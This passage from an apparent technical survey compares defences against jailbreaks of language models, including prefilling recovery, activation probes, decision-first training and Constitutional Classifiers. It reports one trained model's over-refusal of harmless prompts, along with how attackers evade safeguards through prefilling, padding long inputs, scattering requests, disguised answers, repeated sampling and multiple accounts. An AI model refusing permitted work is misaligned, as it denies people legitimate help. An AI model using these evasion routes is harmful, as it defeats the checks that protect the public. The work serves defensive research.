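| Recovery training | 47.0% to 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Rethinking | 79.2% to 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe | 99.7% to 100% | 0.4% |

The false refusals in the last two rows are not directly comparable with those above because they count only harmless answers that the checks stopped, not the model's own refusals, which still occur. A user of Gemma with the probe would therefore see a refusal on roughly 14% of these prompts. On seven ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the probe stopped at most 1.8% of answers.

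Rethinking works only as well as the model's own refusals. With the defence, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate was over 95% even after 500 prefilled tokens, compared with below 25% after 100 tokens without it. The defence worked less well on a DeepSeek model, although the probe still detected nearly all the harm. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that poorly aligned reasoning models can have a strong internal signal and still comply.

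The team also tested GCG and three attacks that rewrite the prompt, with a check every 25 tokens. On Gemma, the probe cut the average success rate from more than 50% to 2%. Recovery training did not help against AutoDAN, one of these attacks, which succeeded 94% of the time with it and 92% without. An attack counted as stopped if any check raised a flag, even if some harmful text had already appeared.

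For a model with 8 billion parameters, a probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, roughly as long as generating one token. A check every 25 tokens would add about 4% to the generation time. Rethinking every 100 tokens could require up to 20% more tokens. A separate classifier of the same size took nearly 500 milliseconds to process a 10,000-token answer and needed 938 MB of extra memory, compared with 2 to 3 MB for the probe.

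Another decoding method revises the whole answer at once. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a draft and repeatedly adjusts the scores of its tokens at every position, guided by a separate model that rates answers. Because later tokens can change directly, a harmful opening has less influence over them. In a small test with 50 requests, prefilling never succeeded on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at any of three lengths. Drawing 32 answers and returning the highest-rated one was much less robust, since every draw continued from the same harmful opening.

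### Training at late positions

Recovery training covers harmful text at the start of an answer, but Lyu and colleagues had found that harmful text inserted into the middle of a refusal also works. In June 2026 they proposed training a model on the insertions from which it is least likely to recover. For each example, they cut the refusal at 32 random positions and add the same 50-token harmful passage at each. They then score each partial answer $\tau$ by

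$$\Phi(\tau)=H(\tau)-R(\tau).$$

Here $H$ is the average log-probability of the next tokens of the harmful answer. $R$ is the same average for a short return to refusing, using the most likely of four candidates. A high score means the model is more likely to continue the harmful answer than to return to refusing. The method selects the position with the highest score and trains the model to give the original refusal from there. As in recovery training, harmless instructions help keep the model useful.

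The comparison below uses 100-token harmful passages. The recovery-trained models also practised on 50-token passages, but only at the start of an answer:

| Model | Attack | Recovery training | Late-position training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Insertion in a refusal | 34.3% | 5.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Prefilling | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insertion in a refusal | 35.3% | 10.4% |
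| Llama-3.1-8B | Prefilling | 29.0% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Insertion in a refusal | 24.8% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prefilling | 22.6% | 29.2% |

Late-position training greatly reduced the success of insertions, but had no consistent advantage against prefilling. Training at many positions therefore doesn't necessarily protect a model against long prefilled passages. Attacks also succeeded more often under both methods when the harmful passage was longer, perhaps because the training used passages of only one length.

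On Llama-2-7B-Chat, late-position training cut GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5% and PAIR's from 7.5% to 1.0%. These tests compared late-position training only with the original model, so recovery training might have achieved much of the same gain. Lyu and colleagues call their method a first attempt, and their main results don't measure false refusals.

Inserting text into a refusal requires the same access as prefilling, which most users of a chat service don't have. The training would matter beyond such attacks if models sometimes start to refuse and then produce harmful content without any inserted text, as Fable 5.1 did in some of the answers that Franco read. In that case, the training might lower $g$, the chance of harm after a refusing opening, but nobody has measured this.

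### Writing down a decision before the reply

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) uses the strong influence of early tokens. In each turn, the model writes a brief assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. Because the reply follows the decision in the same text, it tends to match that decision.

The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations of several turns. In one version, a simple rule rewards the model if its decision in the last turn matches the known type of conversation and a reply follows. In the other, a classifier judges the reply, and the model may also redirect the user to something safe. They then tested both versions on five sets of multi-turn attacks:

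| Model and version | Safe answers, average | Safe answers, human-written attacks | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, XSB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rule | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, classifier | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, rule | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
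| Qwen3-8B, classifier | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The method makes the models much safer but has large drawbacks. Three of the four trained versions refused at least half of the XSB prompts that look dangerous but are harmless. The researchers describe this drawback as modest. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, but those tests don't use the chat format, so they never trigger the assessment or the decision. On MT-Bench, which does use it, Llama's score fell from 6.20 to 5.86 with the rule and 5.21 with the classifier, while Qwen's rose.

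The decision line provides most of the protection. Without it, Llama resisted human-written attacks less well than the original model did, while removing the assessment reduced safety much less. When the researchers inserted a refusing decision into the text, even untrained models replied safely every time. A compliant decision made untrained models much less safe, but the trained ones still gave mostly safe replies, so training had also changed the replies.

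Prefilling can still defeat the method. The researchers prefilled the model's response with a decision to refuse, followed by the start of a harmful reply. The trained Llama resisted short prefills well but became less safe as they got longer. With longer prefills, the trained Qwen was little better than the untrained one. The defence assumes that an attacker controls only the user's messages.

To test repeated sampling, the team drew 12 answers to each of 104 direct requests at various sampling settings. The trained models almost never switched to a compliant decision. But no version, trained or untrained, gave harmful answers to more than 9% of the requests, so the test had little room to show an improvement. Twelve answers per request are also too few to reveal rare failures.

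### Which attacks each defence has faced

Percentages in the table below are attack success rates unless marked otherwise, and "untested" means that none of the experiments described here covered that attack. Adaptive attackers use the defended model's outputs or gradients to improve their prompts.

| Method | Prefilling | Repeated sampling | Many-shot prompts | Long contexts | Adaptive attackers |
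| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery training | Tested: 4.5% after 40 tokens; 47–61% refusals after 500 | Tested: 11.3% over varied settings | Untested | Untested | Tested: 52% with GCG and 50 answers |
| Constrained fine-tuning | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Circuit breakers (Llama 3 8B) | Tested: 3.3% | Tested: 52% after 10,000 altered requests | Untested | Untested | Tested: 2.5% with GCG; 11% with GCG and 50 answers |
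| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | Tested: 79–94% refusals after 500 tokens | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested with attacks aimed at the checks |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | Tested: at least 99.7% stopped after 500 tokens | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested with attacks aimed at the probe; 2% with known attacks |
| Revising the whole answer | Tested: 0% on 50 requests | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
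| Late-position training (Llama 2) | Tested: 21.2% after 100 tokens | Untested | Untested | Untested | Tested: 2.5% with GCG; 1.0% with PAIR |
| *ShallowDefend* | Tested: protection fades with length | Tested: at most 9% within 12 answers | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The two empty columns matter because long prompts could interfere with the signals these defences use. A many-shot prompt contains dozens of examples in which an assistant header, or an imitation of one, comes just before a compliant answer, so inserting the header again might lead the model to comply. Unrelated text could also weaken the assessment that *ShallowDefend* relies on, as it weakened refusals in some long-document tests. These are guesses, but testing them would only require running the existing defences on the existing long prompts.

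Repeated sampling could also get past the probe. If the probe had an independent 2% chance of missing each harmful answer to a request, an attacker would need 50 harmful answers on average to get one through.

### Attackers who know the defence or hold the weights

An attacker who knows how these defences work could search for prompts that lead to harmful answers while the activations the probe reads look harmless, or could target the written decision in *ShallowDefend*. *ShallowDefend* replayed fixed conversations and names adaptive attackers as an open problem. The good results for both methods are therefore weaker evidence than the worse results for recovery training and circuit breakers, which other teams later attacked with many more attempts.

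None of these methods restricts someone who runs an open model on their own computer, because they can use the original versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, which remain public and lack the added training. Constrained fine-tuning works only where a company controls the training, and checks during an answer work only where it controls the software. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method.

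The probe still worked after fine-tuning changed the model's weights, as long as the operator kept it running. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, it still stopped more than 99% of harmful answers with 100 prefilled tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it stopped about 90% on Gemma and nearly all on Llama 2. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could therefore keep using such a probe even when a customer's data has removed the model's refusals.

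## Separate classifiers and limits on attempts

A safety classifier reads an answer and scores how harmful it is, without having to continue the text. A compliant opening makes a model with shallow alignment likely to continue harmfully, but it only gives the classifier more evidence. The classifier can also catch an answer that opens with a refusal and turns harmful later, as some of Fable 5.1's answers did in Franco's test.

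An input classifier reads only the prompt, so it can stop an attack before the model writes anything, but it can't take the answer into account. An output classifier reads only the answer, so a disguised request doesn't mislead it, but it can miss an answer whose harmful meaning depends on the prompt. An exchange classifier reads the prompt and the answer together.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

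*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described Anthropic's first system of this kind, which paired an input classifier with an output classifier. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then used a model without refusal training to generate examples of each kind, and trained the classifiers on those examples.

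The output classifier updates its score after every token, and the service stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. For an answer with $T$ tokens and a label $y$ (1 if the whole answer is harmful, 0 if not), the main part of the training loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\left(y,\;p(y=1\mid x_{1:t})\right),$$

where $x_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the standard penalty for a wrong probability. Every position adds to the loss, so the classifier also learns from late positions, which ordinary refusal training barely changes.

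The service may still stop an answer too late. In a test with 10,000 attacks, 1.17% of the answers already contained harmful information when the output classifier stopped them.

An estimated 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype, and none got it to answer all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. When the team replayed a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's refusals alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% rate was low because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. None of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking, although the team did not measure how often testers tried it.

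A later, more practical version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the same work. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computation. In a public trial in February 2025, 339 people attacked the system and four got answers to all eight questions. One of the four found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all requests in a field.

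### Constitutional Classifiers++

The successor dates from January 2026, and its developers presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a benchmark of hard science questions, two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

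The team therefore replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, always using the prompt as context. This needed 50% more computation than the older system because a larger classifier now processed the answers.

To save computation, a lighter classifier screened every exchange first and passed only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first stage can be set to flag anything doubtful.

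In the final design, the first stage is a probe on the activations that the main model computes anyway. It combines activations from all layers into one score $z_t$ per token. Unlike the probe in Any-Depth Alignment, it reads ordinary tokens and needs no inserted header. During training, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token could not raise an alarm:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k}.$$

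The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. With an ordinary loss, the probe would learn to treat harmless openings as suspicious. The team therefore weighted each position by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

A position with a smoothed score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for rating a harmless opening as harmless, but a heavy one for raising a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

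When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The table compares the four designs:

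| Design | Computation, relative to the older design | Traffic refused | Serious failures found | Testers' attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final design needs about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation, and Anthropic puts the added cost at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The design refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with the team's newer build of the older design, which refused 0.073%. Both intermediate designs refused fewer harmless queries than the final one.

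### What counted as a successful attack

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of expected details, and an answer qualified if it earned at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets qualifying answers to more than five of the eight questions. The testers found one, after 30 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that gets qualifying answers to all eight.

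The rate of one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per 1,000, counts only strategies that work on most of the questions, so it is not the probability that a single attempt succeeds. It would leave out an attack that got only one dangerous answer, although ASR@N would count that attack as a success.

The evidence that each design was safer than the last is also weak. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious failures on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The guarded model, some of the questions and the rewards also changed between rounds. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, using automated tools and much effort.

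Cunningham and colleagues do not report how the success rate changes with the number of attempts, or how detection rates change with prompt length. The testers could repeat requests as often as they liked, so the result includes some repeated sampling, mixed with everything else they tried. When the team compared probes and classifiers on about 7,000 stored attacks, they cut the text to 20,000 tokens, far below the longest prompts that current models accept.

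*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a 2026 post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that automated search can still defeat both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Both companies learned of the result before publication and have developed countermeasures. In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* still found that a well-resourced attacker could evade the exchange classifier Anthropic was then using. That test scored exchanges one at a time, so it doesn't show how well monitoring across many exchanges would have worked.

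### Classifiers and long inputs

Classifiers are usually language models themselves, so dilution can affect them too. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 13 open safety classifiers, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. They hid a short harmful or harmless passage in Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the share of harmful passages that the classifiers caught fell from 76.0% to 25.1%, while their accuracy on harmless passages hardly changed. Individual classifiers differed greatly:

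| Classifier | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

WildGuard's performance collapsed partly because many of its outputs contained no readable verdict, which the researchers counted as errors. At the greatest length tested, about 40% of its outputs had this problem.

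A control test used inputs of the same lengths, filled with copies of the harmful passage, and detection fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Most of the loss in the main test therefore came from the harmless text around the passage, and a smaller part came from length itself. The control may understate the effect of length, because each copy gives the classifier another chance to detect the harm.

In six of the classifiers, the researchers measured attention at the position where the model gives its verdict. From the shortest texts to the longest, the share on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while the share on the filler rose. The text had grown 128-fold, so the classifiers still focused on the passage far more than if they had spread their attention evenly. In the control with repeated passages, attention to harmful text did not fall.

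Two further tests examined why the classifiers miss harmful passages in long texts. When the six classifiers were limited to the harmful passage, they caught 70.2%, compared with 47.8% for the full text. When they were limited to an equal amount of random filler, they flagged 24.0%. The team then increased attention to the harmful passage in the 5% of heads that most reliably picked it out. An eightfold increase raised detection by only 6.4 percentage points, and the same change in random heads did not help. Weaker attention in these heads therefore explains part of the loss in detection, but apparently not most of it.

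The classifiers caught slightly more harmful passages when the surrounding filler was on the same topic than when it was unrelated. In the tests by Shah and colleagues, same-topic filler had weakened Llama's refusals most. An attacker who chooses filler to weaken the model's refusals may therefore make the harmful passage slightly easier for a classifier to catch.

*LongGuard* also proposes two repairs that need no training. One cuts the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole text if the classifier flags any piece. The other sharpens the softmax in the selected heads, so that high-scoring tokens receive more of the attention. It requires access to the classifier's weights. In both cases a table, fitted in advance, selects the setting for each length. The averages for the six classifiers were:

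| Measure | Original | Pieces | Sharper attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many-shot prompts caught | 73.6% | 100% | 79.8% |
| Requests in long harmless text caught | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| False alarms on harmless test samples | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Text processed at 32,768 words, relative to one normal check | 1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Checking a document in pieces raises more false alarms because each piece is another chance for an error, just as each repeated attempt gives an attacker another chance to succeed. At 32,768 words, the false-alarm rate was 34.9% with 64 pieces and 75.5% with 512. The rate could be higher for real documents, because the team had removed any Wikipedia text that its filtering classifiers flagged. Checking small pieces also can't detect a harmful aim that an attacker has scattered across a document, as in the experiments by Fu and colleagues, because no single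 piece contains the whole aim.

None of the tested classifiers was Anthropic's. Sharma and colleagues included long attacks in their training data, which may make their classifiers more robust. But the move to an exchange classifier could make padding the prompt more effective, because the padding can dilute the text this classifier reads, whereas an output classifier reads only the answer. Testing both kinds on the same long prompts would show whether this matters.

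### Combining a classifier with a limit on attempts

A classifier lowers the per-attempt success probability $p$, and a limit on attempts lowers $N$. In the earlier example of a model that opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time, $p$ was 0.0008. If a classifier independently catches a share $c$ of harmful answers, the chance of at least one success becomes

$$1-\left(1-p(1-c)\right)^N.$$

With $c=0.99$, the probability per attempt falls to 0.000008:

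| Defence | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals only | 55% | over 99.9% |
| Refusals and an independent 99% classifier | 0.8% | 55% |

With the classifier, an attacker needs 100 times as many attempts for the same chance of success. Whether that is enough depends on how many attempts the service allows. A cap of 1,000 would keep the risk for this request below 1%, but without a cap the classifier would only delay the attacker.

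A rate limit caps requests per minute or day. A patient attacker can still make just as many attempts, but they take longer, which gives the company time to notice the attack and fix the weakness. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers.

Bans make use of the classifier's successes as well. In the example, an attacker would on average trigger 99 flags before one harmful answer got through. If the service closed an account after ten flags, the chance of a success before the ban would be

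$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 9.6\%,$$

however many attempts the rate limit allowed. With ten such accounts, the chance would be about 63%. Bans therefore work only if new accounts are hard to get. UK AISI ran its tests on accounts exempt from bans, and notes that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned.

Mistaken flags limit how strict a ban can be. If a service refuses 0.05% of queries by mistake, someone who sends 100 a day will trigger a flag about every 20 days, and ten in under seven months. Some users will trigger far more. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. A service would need to count flags over a short period, or have a person review them before closing an account.

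A company can also look for repeated requests. A thousand versions of one request stand out even if no single version does, and the random misspellings used in Best-of-N jailbreaking don't change its meaning. UK AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines defences that track earlier requests, including one that groups similar requests and sends suspicious groups to a judge. Detection is harder when an attacker spreads related requests over accounts that the service can't connect.

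Limiting attempts per account does little against two of the attacks described earlier. A many-shot prompt may succeed on the first attempt, so the relevant limit is on input length. Prompt injection spreads the attempts over many users' agents, so each account may make only one.

### When the layers fail together

The calculation with $c=0.99$ assumes that the classifier's misses are spread at random over harmful answers. Suppose instead that it catches every harmful answer to 99% of requests and none to the remaining 1%, so that it still catches 99% overall. After 1,000 attempts per request, the average success rate would be about 0.6%, and after 100,000 it would be 1% and rise no further. These averages are lower than in the independent case, but the classifier gives no protection for that 1% of requests. An attacker who finds a disguise that the classifier always misses can reuse it for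 any request without searching again. This is why Anthropic's tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

A model's refusals and the classifier can also fail for the same reason. Disguising the purpose of a request may fool both, and a very long input may weaken both. When this happens, the harmful answers that get past the refusals are harder than average for the classifier to catch, so a detection rate measured on plainly harmful text will be too high. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their external classifier agreed less about which attacks were harmful than two external classifiers did. This makes the probe and classifier a better combination than two external classifiers, but it doesn't show that they fail independently.

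Weaker classifiers provide much less protection against repetition. In *Red-TTT* (2026), a best-of-N attack on Llama-3-8B succeeded 64.5% of the time without a classifier and 45.5% to 50.5% of the time with one of three open input classifiers. The safeguards on Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar weakness against repeated prompt injection.

These measures, like the defences in the previous section, do not restrict someone who runs an open model on their own computer, because that person can leave out the classifier and has no account that can be banned. A company that hosts an open model can protect its own service, but an attacker it bans can run the same weights elsewhere.
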